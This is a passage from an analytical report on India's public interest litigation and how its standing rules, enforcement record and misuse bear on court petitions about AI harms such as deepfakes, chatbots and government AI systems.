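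Delhi's air is still unhealthy. Down To Earth's *How the M C Mehta case rewrote Delhi's clean air playbook* reports that fine particle pollution at the city's five oldest monitoring stations has fallen by 46 percent since 2012, but needs to fall by another 60 percent to meet the clean air standard. The magazine, which has close links to Agarwal's research group, credits the litigation with the improvement but does not compare Delhi with other cities.

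In March 2026 the Supreme Court closed Mehta's petition after 40 years and opened five new cases on its own motion, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Continuing Mandamus and Docket Management* (2026). By November it was asking Delhi and three neighbouring states how they controlled polluting vehicles. Hindustan Times' *SC seeks answers from Delhi, three states on vehicle pollution control measures* (2026) reports that vehicles account for 23 percent of the region's winter pollution, more than any other source. The Court can order cleaner engines, but they will reduce pollution less if the number of vehicles keeps growing.

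### Sexual harassment rules in *Vishaka*

In 1992 Bhanwari Devi, who worked for a women's development programme in the state of Rajasthan, reported that a group of men had raped her after she tried to stop a child marriage. India then had no law specifically about sexual harassment at work. Vishaka and other women's groups petitioned the Supreme Court to protect working women in general, leaving the punishment of the men to the criminal courts.

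The Court issued guidelines in August 1997 and declared them binding on public and private employers until Parliament passed a law. Employers had to prohibit harassment and set up a complaints committee. The committee needed a woman as chair, women as at least half its members, and an outside member familiar with the subject. The Court based these rules on the constitutional rights to equality, to life and to practise an occupation, and on a United Nations treaty on discrimination against women that India had ratified in 1993. The government's lawyer helped the judges find a solution instead of opposing the petition.

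The guidelines set no penalty for employers who ignored them and created no agency to inspect workplaces. In 2012, after a further petition, the Court found that many states and employers had still not complied properly and issued new orders.

Parliament's 2013 law kept the main features of the committees and added a fine for employers that failed to set them up. The Court therefore clearly influenced the law's content, but its effect on the timing is unclear. Women's groups had campaigned for a law for years, and the upper house passed the bill in February 2013, two months after a gang rape in Delhi led to mass protests. The guidelines may even have delayed the law, since a government can more easily put off legislating when a temporary rule is in place.

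Compliance remained patchy. In 2023 the Court cited a newspaper's finding that 16 of 30 national sports federations had not set up a committee. It is harder to tell whether harassment has become less common. A good committee encourages women to report it, so a rise in complaints could mean that the rules are working.

In Frontline's *Case for inclusive courts* (2017), the lawyer Jayna Kothari credits the relaxed standing rule with making this protection possible. The rule let the women's groups ask for a general remedy, whereas Bhanwari Devi might have obtained one only for herself. The kind of rule the Court chose is the most useful part of the precedent for AI, because the Court could similarly require companies to give people harmed by a chatbot somewhere to complain without deciding how safe a model must be. *Vishaka* also suggests that many companies would ignore such a rule if nobody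 checked.

### School meals and the right to food

In 2001 several Indian states were in drought while government warehouses held large stocks of grain. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court. According to I-CONnect's *Socioeconomic Rights and Constitutional Legitimacy in India*, the group at first accused six states of failing to provide adequate food, and the petition later covered every state. Gauri describes how the litigation revealed two facts that officials had reason to hide: how much grain the government was holding back, and that states could afford school meals they had claimed were beyond their means.

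In November 2001 the Court told governments to deliver eight existing food and welfare schemes in full, and treated the benefits as legal entitlements. A family could then demand its grain as a right instead of depending on an official's willingness to provide it. The Court later barred governments from ending or cutting the schemes without its permission.

School meals were the clearest example. India had run a national scheme since 1995, but most states gave pupils uncooked grain to take home. The Court ordered every state to serve a cooked lunch in government and government-aided primary schools on at least 200 days a year. Each meal had to contain at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein. States had six months to comply, but some, including Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, took more than two years.

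In 2002 the Court appointed commissioners to investigate complaints and report which governments were disobeying its orders, though the commissioners could not punish anyone. The Right to Food Campaign, a national network of activists, gave them much of their information, since its volunteers could visit schools and see whether lunch was being served. The Court used such reports to issue more than fifty interim orders. In *Food from the Courts*, Mander (2012) regards this independent system of enforcement as one of the case's main achievements, along with the expansion of the schemes. Harsh Mander was a special commissioner in the case, so he knew the system well but was judging work he took part in.

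There is good evidence that the meals helped children. The economist Farzana Afridi compared what some children in rural Madhya Pradesh ate on a school day with what others ate on a day off. She estimated that the lunches eliminated the average pupil's protein deficiency and reduced the calorie deficiency by almost 30 percent. Her study does not measure the effect of the litigation. Tamil Nadu had served cooked lunches across the state since 1982 without a court order, and other states might eventually have followed. The Court probably made them start sooner and made the programme harder to cut.

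Parliament passed the National Food Security Act in 2013, giving up to two thirds of the population a right to subsidised grain. *Enforcing Socioeconomic Rights in Neoliberal* (2020) presents the Court as pivotal to the Act's passage because it gave activists a forum. But the activists also lobbied politicians directly, and the party that won the 2009 election had promised such a law. Friedman and Maiorano (2017), in *The limits of prescription*, argue that the Court sought compliance through negotiation and never simply imposed its will on the government. Their account fits the record of repeated orders and missed deadlines better than the idea that a single judgment created the right to food.

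### What made the orders work

In each case, the judges could choose a remedy that somebody had already tried or could easily describe. Delhi had tested CNG buses, Tamil Nadu had shown that a poor state could feed its pupils, and a complaints committee required no new technology. Some AI harms have similar remedies, such as labels on AI-generated images, though people can remove the labels. No equivalent exists for restoring public trust in information, and researchers still disagree about how to control very capable AI systems.

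Orders also worked better when a public body could carry them out. Delhi's transport department could take a bus off the road, and a state education department could pay for lunches. *Vishaka* depended on huge numbers of employers with no regulator over them, and compliance was poor. A petition about a government's use of AI would have an obvious respondent, but one about a private chatbot might involve the ministries for technology, health and consumer affairs, and each could say that another was responsible.

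The Court could tell whether officials had obeyed its orders on buses and lunches because both are easy to count. It could also count labels on AI-generated images, but the total would not show whether voters were less deceived. The order for 17 cities to write action plans had the same weakness, since a city could obey it without making the air any cleaner.

The petitioners in the right to food case were organised and persistent, and *Between Starvation and Globalization* attributes the case's success partly to the unusual relationship between civil society and the courts. Groups concerned about AI could also keep a case going for years, but they would find it harder to monitor compliance. Volunteers can see whether people are being fed, but a developer may be the only one who knows whether it has changed a model as ordered.

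Greenstone and Hanna add public demand to these conditions. Air pollution is difficult to avoid, even for people who can buy bottled water, and the *Times of India* mentioned it about three times as often as water pollution. They think this demand encouraged the Court to act and officials to obey. When they compared cities by literacy and by newspaper coverage of pollution, the estimated benefits of the converter rule were larger where demand was probably higher in five of six results, but only one result was statistically significant.

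The table gives judgments of how well some possible AI petitions fit the four more practical conditions. The entries are not predictions of who would win.

| Harm | Known remedy | Responsible public body | Compliance a court can measure | Organised petitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government software wrongly stops families' food rations | Restore the rations and have staff check decisions | State food department | Yes | Food campaigners |
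| A chatbot encourages distressed users to harm themselves | Partial, such as age limits and referrals to helplines | Divided among several | Partly | Families and child safety groups |
| Deepfakes mislead voters | Partial, such as labels and removal | Election Commission, during campaigns | Yes for labels, no for voters' beliefs | Election watchdogs |
| People lose trust in all information | None agreed | None | No | Few |
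| AI systems may escape human control in future | Disputed | None with clear responsibility | No agreed test | AI safety groups |

The first claim fits the conditions best, but it is the least diffuse. The last two are much more diffuse and meet few of the conditions. Petitioners could improve their chances by asking for a remedy narrower than the harm that worries them. Mehta complained about the air of an entire city, but the orders that officials carried out concerned lead in petrol, the age of taxis and the fuel in buses. A group worried about elections might likewise ask the Election Commission to make parties label AI-generated advertisements and keep a public record of them. This would not protect voters from anonymous fakes, but a court could check whether the parties had complied.

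## Misuse of public interest litigation and attempts to narrow it

The relaxed standing rule behind these successes has also caused three problems. Some people file petitions for their own ends, better-off people may gain more from PIL than the poor people it was meant to help, and judges have used PIL to make orders against people who never had a hearing. A court can stop publicity seekers by questioning their motives, but that doesn't protect a family whose home is at risk from a well-intentioned petition.

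### Petitions filed for gain, politics or publicity

In *Subhash Kumar v. State of Bihar* (1991), a man asked the Supreme Court to stop the Tata Iron and Steel Company from discharging waste from its coal washeries into the Bokaro river. The Court found that he had been buying the waste, a coal slurry, and that the company had refused to sell him more. It dismissed the petition and ordered him to pay costs. In the same judgment, the Court declared that the right to life includes clean water and air, and environmental petitioners have cited the case ever since.

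A company that sells an AI model could similarly pay someone to file a petition about the dangers of a competitor's model. Those dangers might still be real, so a bad motive is a better reason to check the evidence carefully than to ignore it.

Other petitions mainly bring attention to the people who file them. Gauri mentions requests to rename India "Hindustan" and to replace the national anthem with one the petitioner proposed. The Chief Justice heard part of the proposed anthem sung in court.

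Petitioners also use PIL to get what they cannot win through ordinary politics. The Leaflet's *Is 'Abolition' the answer to the PIL problem?* quotes the legal scholar Gautam Bhatia, who wrote in 2019 that some petitioners now ask courts to restrict other people's rights. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court ordered cinemas to play the national anthem before every film, though it made this optional in 2018. A petitioner could likewise cite fear of deepfakes to seek a ban on AI-made political satire.

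A weak petition can help the organisation it targets. Critics call some of these "ambush" petitions, and The Leaflet cites one that two lawyers filed against Vantara, a private zoo. The Supreme Court set up an investigation team, which quickly cleared the zoo despite conservationists' concerns about wildlife trafficking. The speed of the investigation does not prove that the lawyers wanted this result. A hurried petition about a chatbot could do similar damage, because the developer could cite the ruling against later petitioners with better evidence.

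### Who wins in the Supreme Court

Gauri used Supreme Court records to test the complaint that PIL now serves the middle classes, starting with the volume of PIL cases. Between 1997 and 2007 the Court took in about 260 PIL matters a year out of roughly 60,000 in total, or 0.4 percent. PIL was therefore unlikely to be a major cause of delay in other cases, although one large environmental case can take far more of the judges' time than a routine appeal.

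To find out who won, he collected 310 cases from a legal database. Eighty-six concerned the rights of women and children, and 180 concerned scheduled castes, scheduled tribes and other backward classes, which are official categories for groups that have faced exclusion. The other 44 were cases the Court had explicitly called PIL.

Researchers read each judgment and recorded the social class of the people whose interests were at stake. If a lawyer sued on behalf of child labourers, the researchers recorded the children's class, not the lawyer's. They counted professionals, landowners, business people and most employees with formal jobs as advantaged. The disadvantaged were mainly labourers, peasants, prisoners and members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes.

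| Period | Win rate of advantaged claimants | Win rate of disadvantaged claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1989 | 57.9% | 71.4% |
| 1990–1999 | 68.1% | 47.1% |
| 2000–2008 | 73.3% | 47.2% |

The difference before 1990 could be due to chance, but the later differences are statistically significant. Gauri concluded that judges had probably become less sympathetic to claims by the poor. He thought it unlikely that poor claimants had begun to bring weaker cases just as advantaged claimants began to bring stronger ones.

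The table is weaker evidence about PIL than it looks. Only 44 of the 310 cases were explicitly PIL, and the researchers could not identify the claimant's class in 45 percent of those. The mix of subjects also matters. Claimants won 84 percent of the cases about women and children, where most claimants were advantaged, but only 51 percent of the cases about castes and tribes, where most were not. Gauri found a similar reversal around 1990 within the caste and tribe cases, so the mix cannot explain everything. But some of the advantaged claimants in those cases may have been challenging quotas for disadvantaged groups, which is a different kind of claim.

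The study is least informative about diffuse harm. When a case was about something like protecting a river or forest, the researchers usually could not assign a class to the people who would benefit, so they left the case out of the win rates. Most petitions about AI and elections would be left out for the same reason.

In a forthcoming paper summarised by The Leaflet, Pranav Verma examined 750 reported Supreme Court PIL cases from the past 45 years and found that poor or disadvantaged litigants had brought only 10 percent of them. This means that the Court usually learns what poor people need from someone else. It does not prove that the middle classes have captured PIL, since PIL was originally meant to let other people sue for the poor.

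The same could happen with AI. A city professional is more likely to notice a deepfake of a politician than to notice that software has removed a farm labourer from a food ration list, and can find a lawyer more easily than the labourer can. The Court may never hear about the labourer's claim, even though it is the stronger one.

### Slum demolitions in Delhi

Anuj Bhuwania, a legal scholar and anthropologist, makes a more basic criticism in his book *Courting the People* (2017). He told an interviewer at the Mercatus Center, a US research centre, that when he studied law in the 1990s, his teachers treated PIL as perhaps India's greatest gift to the world's law. He came to think that its loose procedure gave judges too much power, and that this harmed slum residents in Delhi, among others.

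Some of the cases that threatened slum residents' homes began as complaints about something else. In 1996 Almitra Patel, an engineer, petitioned the Supreme Court about how cities handled rubbish. In 2000 the Court blamed Delhi's slums for much of the city's waste. It told officials to stop people from settling on public land, and compared giving an evicted squatter a new plot to rewarding a pickpocket. In March 2003, in a case brought by a manufacturers' association, the Delhi High Court ordered officials to clear unauthorised buildings from the banks of the Yamuna river. The demolitions that followed in 2004 destroyed the homes of more than 100,000 people, by common estimates.

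The way PIL cases are set up left the residents out. The parties are normally just the petitioner and the city's agencies, and nobody has to name the people who live on the land or notify them of the hearing. The agencies had little reason to defend the residents, and some wanted the land cleared. Residents who found out in time could ask to join the case, but judges who already regarded them as trespassers often saw no need to hear them.

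A court can also continue a case without the person who started it, as Sheela Barse found, and can extend it to new subjects. Bhuwania describes a Delhi High Court case that began with an organisation's complaint about illegal construction and grew to cover the whole city, with lawyers inspecting neighbourhoods for the court. By then, the judges were choosing the problem, gathering the evidence and deciding the remedy.

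Published judgments give little idea of how public interest litigation works, because courts make many of the important decisions in interim orders. Bhuwania told the Mercatus Center that the Supreme Court had been hearing the same forest case every week for almost 25 years.

Some reviewers replied that Bhuwania blames procedure for what judges chose to do. The judges who ordered demolitions held harsh views about slums and might have expressed them in ordinary lawsuits too. Other judges used the same open procedure to order meals for schoolchildren. In 2019 the Delhi High Court protected slum residents in a PIL case brought by Ajay Maken, a politician from the opposition Congress party, after the railways demolished hundreds of homes in Delhi's Shakur Basti. The court held that the authorities must survey and consult residents before evicting them. A strict rule against politically motivated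 petitions might have kept that case out of court.

The reviewers are right that PIL does not determine what judges will order. But ordinary lawsuit rules make it harder for a judge to act on a prejudice, because the people who stand to lose must be notified and can challenge the evidence. PIL left it to the judge whether to provide those protections. The Supreme Court had recognised their value in 1985, when it held that Bombay should normally give pavement dwellers notice and a chance to object before evicting them, although it allowed the city to evict them later.

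An AI petition could hurt people who are not in court in less obvious ways. Suppose a parent asks a court to restrict companion chatbots because they encourage some distressed teenagers to harm themselves. The government might agree to a broad ban, and the developer might not appear. Adults who find the chatbots helpful, including disabled people who use them to practise conversation, would then lose the service without anyone speaking for them. The court could reduce this risk by publishing a notice of the proposed order and inviting users to respond before it makes the order.

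### Checks on petitioners and their claims

The Supreme Court tried to control misuse in *State of Uttaranchal v. Balwant Singh Chaufal* (2010). A lawyer had challenged the appointment of a state's chief legal officer because the officer was over 62, although earlier decisions had settled that such appointments were allowed. The Court called the petition an abuse of process, ordered those behind it to pay 100,000 rupees and gave general directions to other courts.

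According to The Leaflet, the directions require judges to check a petitioner's credentials and satisfy themselves that the petition is accurate and involves a substantial public interest. Judges should give priority to the most serious and urgent cases. They should look for personal or political motives and deter busybodies by imposing exemplary costs, which are meant to punish as well as to reimburse. Every High Court should have written rules for PIL, such as the Delhi rules on petitioners' qualifications and earlier cases, so that the procedure does not depend on the individual judge.

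Checking credentials can help a well-informed petitioner. In a case about a large development project on Great Nicobar island, the Calcutta High Court refused to deny standing to Meena Gupta just because she did not live in the islands. She was a former senior official who had worked on tribal affairs for many years. An AI researcher who petitioned about a risk in their own field could make a similar argument. A villager who had lost food rations because of a software error would have no such record, though they might know more about what had happened. Credentials are also a poor guide to whether a petition would harm someone else, and Almitra Patel's extensive knowledge of waste was little help in judging that about her petition.

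Costs have a more direct effect, but judges can impose them on the wrong people. In 2021 the actor Juhi Chawla and two others asked the Delhi High Court to stop the introduction of 5G mobile networks until the government had shown they were safe. They brought a civil suit, not a PIL, but asked to sue on behalf of the public under the rules for representative suits and public nuisance. The judge dismissed the suit as defective, said it seemed to have been brought for publicity and ordered the claimants to pay 2 million rupees in costs. In January 2022 two other judges reduced the amount to 200,000 rupees and removed the remark about publicity.

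The judge had reasons to be annoyed, since Chawla had shared the link to the online hearing and a stranger had interrupted it by singing songs from her films. But the episode could worry anyone who wants to sue over a disputed risk from AI. If experts disagree about whether a technology is dangerous, a judge may have trouble telling a frivolous claim from one brought before the evidence is settled. A small organisation that cannot afford to lose may therefore decide not to sue.

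Costs orders can also fail to stop the most persistent petitioners. In 2017 the Supreme Court ordered the Suraz India Trust, which had filed 64 unsuccessful cases, to pay 2.5 million rupees and barred it from filing more PILs. Its chairman did not pay, said he lacked the means and sent complaints to India's president. In 2021 the Court found him guilty of contempt. The ban was probably more useful than the costs order, because a court can refuse a petition more easily than it can collect money from someone who can't pay.

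There is little direct evidence on whether the checks work, because researchers have not compared similar courts with and without them. The Supreme Court's workload figures are ambiguous. The Leaflet reports Law Ministry data showing 3,500 pending PILs, 698 of them more than ten years old. The Court admitted 570 in 2025, the most ever, so the checks have not stopped PIL from growing. PILs make up less than 4 percent of pending cases. That share is much larger than the 0.4 percent of new matters that Gauri counted, partly because a PIL can stay open for decades.

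Verma found that petitioners won at least part of what they asked for in about 62 percent of the cases the Court accepted for a full hearing. This suggests that judges remove many weak petitions at the start. They may also remove strong ones, but when orders give no reasons, nobody can tell how many. Verma studied reported cases, which are more likely to be important.

### The Sabarimala hearing

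In 2026 the Indian government asked the Supreme Court to abolish PIL. It did so in a case about Sabarimala, a Hindu temple in Kerala that by custom did not admit women aged 10 to 50. The Indian Young Lawyers Association petitioned against the custom in 2006, and in 2018 the Court struck it down by four votes to one. Justice Indu Malhotra dissented, partly because she thought people who did not worship at the temple could not challenge its practices.

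More than 50 people and groups asked the Court to review the decision. In 2019 the Court referred seven general questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. The seventh asks whether someone outside a religious group may use PIL to challenge that group's practices. Nine judges heard arguments over 16 days in April and May 2026. Seven judges decided *S.P. Gupta*, the leading case on standing, so a nine-judge bench can overrule it.

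Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued for the government that PIL was an exceptional measure for a time when poverty, illiteracy and detention kept huge numbers of people out of court. In *Centre urges Supreme Court to do away with PIL jurisdiction; CJI responds*, Roy quotes his written argument that it was time "not merely to recalibrate Public Interest Litigation, but to remove it". Mehta argued that poor people can now get free legal aid from a district office and that anyone can file a case online. He also alleged that many petitions had hidden backers.

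Chief Justice Surya Kant agreed that courts must be careful about petitioners with "different kinds of agendas", but he thought the courts already were. He told Mehta that the judges might not need to lay down general principles about PIL in this case (Bakshi, 2026, *How Can Non-Devotees Of Lord Ayyappa Challenge Sabarimala Custom?*).

Several judges were more troubled by the particular petition. Justice B.V. Nagarathna pointed out that no devotee had brought it, and that a civil court would have rejected a similar suit because the association had no cause of action. According to Supreme Court Observer's report on the eleventh day, she also asked how an association could have a religious belief when it had no conscience. Justice M.M. Sundresh feared thousands of disputes about how temples conduct worship.

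The judges also objected that the petition relied on newspaper articles. South First's *'That PIL should have been thrown in the dustbin'* (2026) reports that the Chief Justice thought the material belonged in the dustbin. The objection is awkward because the court sometimes opens its own cases in response to news reports. It could also cause problems for people bringing petitions about AI, who often depend on journalists because developers keep the relevant records private.

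Lawyers who supported the 2018 ruling answered that an outsider may be the only person willing to sue. Rajeev Dhavan said the association had acted for Hindu women who might have been reluctant to go to court themselves. A woman who challenges her own temple may have to face her family and neighbours afterwards. Darius Khambata represented a Parsi woman excluded from her community's institutions after she married outside it. Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference* records his argument that if a religious group's approval determined its members' rights, the majority could protect practices that discriminate against the rest.

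Mehta's argument about legal aid also has a gap. A commentator in Supreme Court Observer's *The PIL's "retreat"* points out that the legal aid statute helps eligible individuals with their own cases but has no mechanism for harms that affect everyone, such as air pollution. Free legal advice is useful to a prisoner whom the state has held for too long, but it does not supply the personal injury a voter would ordinarily need to sue over a deepfake. Even if legal aid worked perfectly, it would weaken only the case for representative standing, not Bhagwati's separate argument for citizen standing.

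Legal aid has flaws too. The Leaflet cites a 38 percent fall in paralegal volunteers between 2019 and 2025. The lawyers it interviewed accepted that PIL needs reform but opposed abolishing it. The article also notes that the government has welcomed some results of PIL, including the ruling against instant divorce by Muslim husbands. Since the government is the usual respondent in these cases, it would also benefit from fewer of them.

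K. Parameshwar, the Court-appointed amicus, proposed a middle position. Courts should normally stay out of a religious group's internal disputes, such as those about ritual or administration, whoever brings them. But if a practice seriously affects someone's dignity or control over their own body, he suggested, a strict standing rule should not prevent a court from acting. Standing would then depend partly on how serious the harm is. That would let the strongest cases proceed, but judges would have to assess the harm before hearing most of the evidence about it.

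### What the ruling could mean for AI petitions

The judges reserved their decision on 14 May 2026 and had not delivered it by early December. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case* reported on 25 November that Nagarathna had hinted that the Court would rule before its holiday began on 18 December. The table lists the main possibilities, starting with the narrowest.

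| Possible ruling | Effect on AI petitions |
|---|---|
| The Court leaves the question about outsiders unanswered | No change |
| Outsiders may not challenge a religious group's practices | No direct effect, though respondents would quote the reasoning |
| Outsiders may sue if a practice seriously affects dignity or bodily autonomy | Helpful by analogy for claims about self-harm or sexual deepfakes, less so for loss of trust in information |
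| Outsiders may sue whenever a serious constitutional question arises, as in 2018 | Helpful for claims about elections and other public interests |
| In any subject, only people with a personal grievance may sue, unless they act for someone who cannot | Most claims about diffuse harm would fail, but a lawyer could still sue for poor families who had lost their rations |
| The Court abolishes PIL | Petitioners would need an injury of their own or another procedure, such as a public nuisance suit |

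A ruling confined to religion seems the most likely, given the wording of the question and the Chief Justice's remarks. The last two possibilities would go well beyond what the Court needs to decide and would bring India closer to the American rule.

Even a strict ruling about religion would be a poor guide to most AI cases. A court can tell who belongs to a temple's community, but a national election affects everyone, including a voter who petitions about deepfakes.

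The comparison is closer when a petitioner objects to something other people have chosen. If an organisation petitioned against companion chatbots and no user had complained, a judge could ask Nagarathna's question about the missing devotees. The organisation could reply that some users are children, or that people who depend on a chatbot may not recognise the harm. It would need evidence for this, because *S.P. Gupta* limits when someone can challenge decisions that the people affected accept.

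The judges may also answer in several separate opinions. Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing Sabarimala reference verdict* (2026) notes that the other judges are free to write their own. If they agree on the result for different reasons, High Courts will have to work out which reasons at least five judges supported before applying them to petitions on other subjects.

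## What happened when AI petitions reached courts with open standing

Between December 2025 and November 2026, India's Supreme Court turned away four public interest petitions about AI. The judges said that the subject was a matter of policy, that the government was already working on it, or that the Court could deal with it better outside a lawsuit. Press reports of the hearings do not mention any judge rejecting a petition for lack of standing.

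| Petitioner | Main request | Reason the judges gave | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarati Sah | A licensing system for AI, especially tools that can make deepfakes | The government had published draft rules | The Court disposed of it on 4 December 2025 |
| Kartikeya Rawal | Controls on the use of AI in courts | Training and court administration could deal with the problem | Rawal withdrew it on 5 December 2025 |
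| Narendra Kumar Goswami | Rules for government AI and a list of the systems in use | The issue was technical and a matter of policy | The Court disposed of it on 13 August 2026 |
| Puneet Bhasin | Protection from manipulation by algorithms | The issue needed legislation | The Court referred Bhasin to the government on 30 November 2026 |

When a court "disposes of" a petition, it closes the case without necessarily deciding against the petitioner. The judges did not decide in any of the four cases whether AI had violated anyone's rights. They also did not confirm that the petitioners had standing, because a court can end a case for another reason without settling that question.

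### Licences for deepfake tools

Aarati Sah, an advocate, asked the Court to make the central government license AI systems, particularly those that can imitate a real person's face or voice. Sah also wanted binding standards for large online companies, including Meta and Google, and a supervision scheme run by the technology and telecommunications ministries.

Raghuvanshi, writing for the legal news site LatestLaws, reports that Arvind Datar, a senior lawyer for Meta, told the judges the petition had become pointless. In October the technology ministry had published draft changes to its rules for online platforms, covering AI-generated content, and had invited comments. Mukul Rohatgi, a senior lawyer for Google, agreed. Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi accepted this and ended the case. *Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content* (Bawa, 2025) gives the same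 reason for ending it.

The draft rules covered only part of what Sah wanted. A licence would control who may release a tool that makes deepfakes, whereas rules for platforms control what happens to the deepfakes afterwards. Someone who downloads a model and sends a fake recording privately might never use a platform that the rules cover. The judges could reasonably have thought that the government should choose between the two approaches, but the government had not yet explained its preference to the Court.

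### Invented precedents

The next day the same two judges heard Kartikeya Rawal's petition about the use of AI in courts. Rawal's lawyer, Anupam Lal Das, said that AI tools were inventing judgments and that lower courts had begun to cite them, including Supreme Court decisions that did not exist.

The Chief Justice did not dispute the problem. According to Press Trust of India's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary*, he said that lawyers and judges have a duty to check their sources and that judicial academies already teach this. Das pointed out that the Kerala High Court had a structured mechanism for AI and that the Supreme Court had published a white paper. The Chief Justice still preferred to act through the Court's administration and invited Rawal to email suggestions. Das then withdrew the petition with the judges' permission. The Court had earlier refused to let Sheela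 Barse withdraw her case about children in jails, but it had already taken up that case.

Judges could not claim to lack expertise here, because they know more about legal citations than any ministry does, and anyone with a law library can check whether a judgment exists. The harm is also partly diffuse. A litigant who loses because of an invented precedent can appeal, but once other courts repeat the precedent, the law becomes less reliable for everybody. Training may well be a quicker remedy than litigation. The disadvantage for Rawal is that a person who emails a suggestion has no right to a hearing or a reasoned answer.

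### A list of the government's AI systems

Narendra Kumar Goswami, also an advocate, filed a petition about the central and state governments' own use of AI, as Shrivastava reported in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (2026). According to Press Trust of India's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026), he wanted an expert committee to write binding guidelines, including human oversight of high-risk systems. He wanted the government to audit every system it used for welfare, predictive policing, facial recognition and content moderation, and to publish the results, all within six weeks. He also wanted it to take steps towards an Act of Parliament.

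The judges opened the hearing by saying, "Tell us what can we do." Goswami reduced his demands to one, an affidavit in which the central government would disclose its existing and planned high-risk systems in welfare, policing, surveillance and content regulation. The judges declined that as well. They told him, "We are not experts," and advised him to send the petition to the government as a representation (a formal written request). He had already sent one in February. The Court asked the authorities to consider his suggestions and let him add to them, without giving an opinion on the merits.

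Lack of expertise is a good reason for a court not to write rules on bias audits, but a weaker reason to refuse a request for a list of the police forces that use facial recognition. A judge can order that list without knowing how the software works. The Delhi air pollution case began in a similar way, when the Court told the city's administration to report what it had done.

Some arguments support the judges. No Indian statute defines a "high-risk" AI system, so officials and the petitioner could have argued for months about what belonged on the list. The police may have good reasons to keep some surveillance tools secret. Goswami could have asked individual agencies for records under the Right to Information Act of 2005, although that law exempts several security agencies and he would have had to guess which offices to ask.

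The list would have been most useful to other people, such as a family whose food rations stop. The family cannot challenge the software responsible if they do not know it exists, which is Smuha's knowledge gap. Many of the systems Goswami had in mind do one specialised job, but a ministry could just as easily use a general-purpose model to sort welfare claims without disclosing it.

### A right against manipulation

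Puneet Bhasin's petition came closest to alleging a diffuse harm. Bhasin, another advocate, argued that online platforms' algorithms steer people's attention, opinions and decisions, often without users noticing. Bhasin wanted the Court to recognise "mental sovereignty" as a fundamental right and to protect it from social media and AI.

Justice Bagchi, sitting with Justice V. Mohana, doubted that anyone could separate AI's influence from ordinary learning. Roy reports in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation* that Bagchi said any source of information, "be it an AI or a book", affects how a person thinks. The distinction is difficult because a rule against manipulation has to leave room for honest persuasion. The EU's AI Act attempts such a rule by banning some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But that rule came from a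 legislature, which rather supports Bagchi's view that a court should not draw the line.

The judges called the issue one of "seminal importance" but held that the central government should consider it "in the first instance", since it was complex and would need legislation. Bhasin had written to the government on 18 October, six weeks earlier, and the Court told the authorities to examine that letter and take any necessary steps.

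The judges also saw no need to declare a new right, because they thought *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 decision that made privacy a fundamental right, already supplied the legal foundations. A later petitioner could quote that remark against a government agency that used AI to profile and influence citizens. It would help less against a private platform, because private companies are hard to reach through a writ petition.

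### Deepfakes and artists' work in the Delhi High Court

The Delhi High Court has gone a little further. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, and Rajat Sharma, a journalist who runs India TV, each filed a public interest petition about deepfakes. In November 2024 the court directed a technology ministry committee to study the problem and hear from online platforms, telecom companies and victims. Asia IP's *PIL filed in Delhi High Court addressing unauthorized use of artistic works* (2024) also reports Chief Justice Manmohan's comment that the court had no "magic wand".

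In the same period, the model Kanchan Nagar, the photographer Vikas Saboo and the company behind a stock photography website filed a petition about AI tools that make images from artists' work without consent. They asked for new regulations, changes to the Copyright Act, a block on unregulated apps and an official to handle complaints. They also wanted the law on cheating and impersonation to cover AI-made fakes. The case was pending in late 2024, with the next hearing due on 24 March 2025.

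These petitioners hardly needed a relaxed standing rule, because a photographer whose pictures a developer has copied has suffered a loss himself. They used PIL because they wanted new rules for the whole industry, which an ordinary copyright suit could not give them. Some of their requests, such as the changes to the Copyright Act, were beyond any court's power.

Sharma also sued on his own behalf. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes* that in 2026 the same court permanently barred a group of video channels, individuals and websites from circulating deepfakes of him. His private suit therefore produced an order that named defendants had to obey, whereas his public petition had led to a consultation. Another case that September moved even faster. Jha describes in *Matter not of one lady but about PM* how a woman asked the court to deal with an explicit AI-made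 image of her with the prime minister. The judges heard her urgently, ordered the image removed and gave her police protection.

Both claims came from a person whose own name and image were at issue and who could identify someone to hold responsible. The orders do nothing for a voter misled by a deepfake of Sharma, or for the next person whose face someone uses.

### Breadth, evidence or the judges' view of their role

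The four Supreme Court petitions may have failed because they were too broad. Each petitioner wanted rules for an entire field. According to press accounts, none relied mainly on a particular official's failure to enforce a particular statute, which is the kind of breach mandamus fits best. The accounts also describe few facts about people whom AI had harmed. A judge would find it hard to test Bhasin's claim that algorithms shape everyone's choices, even with good evidence.

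This explanation works well for Sah and Bhasin but less well for Goswami and Rawal. Goswami offered the judges a much narrower order, and they still refused. Rawal complained about a specific, checkable error in an institution the judges themselves run. Their reluctance in these cases seems to reflect a view of what litigation is for. That view is a choice, since in *Vishaka* the Court wrote rules for every employer in the country without waiting for Parliament.

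The judges do not apply this view to every case about algorithms, however. On 4 November 2026, less than four weeks before they heard Bhasin, Bagchi and Mohana sat with the Chief Justice on a petition by Sreerupa Chowdhury about social media and children. The same three judges had told Goswami that they were not experts. Choudhury (2026), in *Supreme Court seeks response from Centre, Meta to plea against social media*, reports that they issued notice to the central government and Meta on Chowdhury's petition.

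Chowdhury made ambitious demands: a national framework, audits of the platforms' algorithms and effective age checks. But she described particular features, such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, and linked them to lost sleep, anxiety and self-harm among adolescents. She alleged breaches of existing laws on information technology and child sexual abuse. She also argued that Meta had agreed to safeguards in Western countries but not in India, which gave the judges a remedy that had already been tried. Children are also the sort of group that PIL was meant to help.

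The Delhi High Court treated a similar petition similarly. Srivastava's *Law teacher moves Delhi High Court to regulate addictive features* reports that a law teacher asked the court to regulate personalised feeds and other allegedly addictive features, and to order five technology companies to pay compensation. In September 2026 the judges asked for the central government's position, according to Srivastava's later report.

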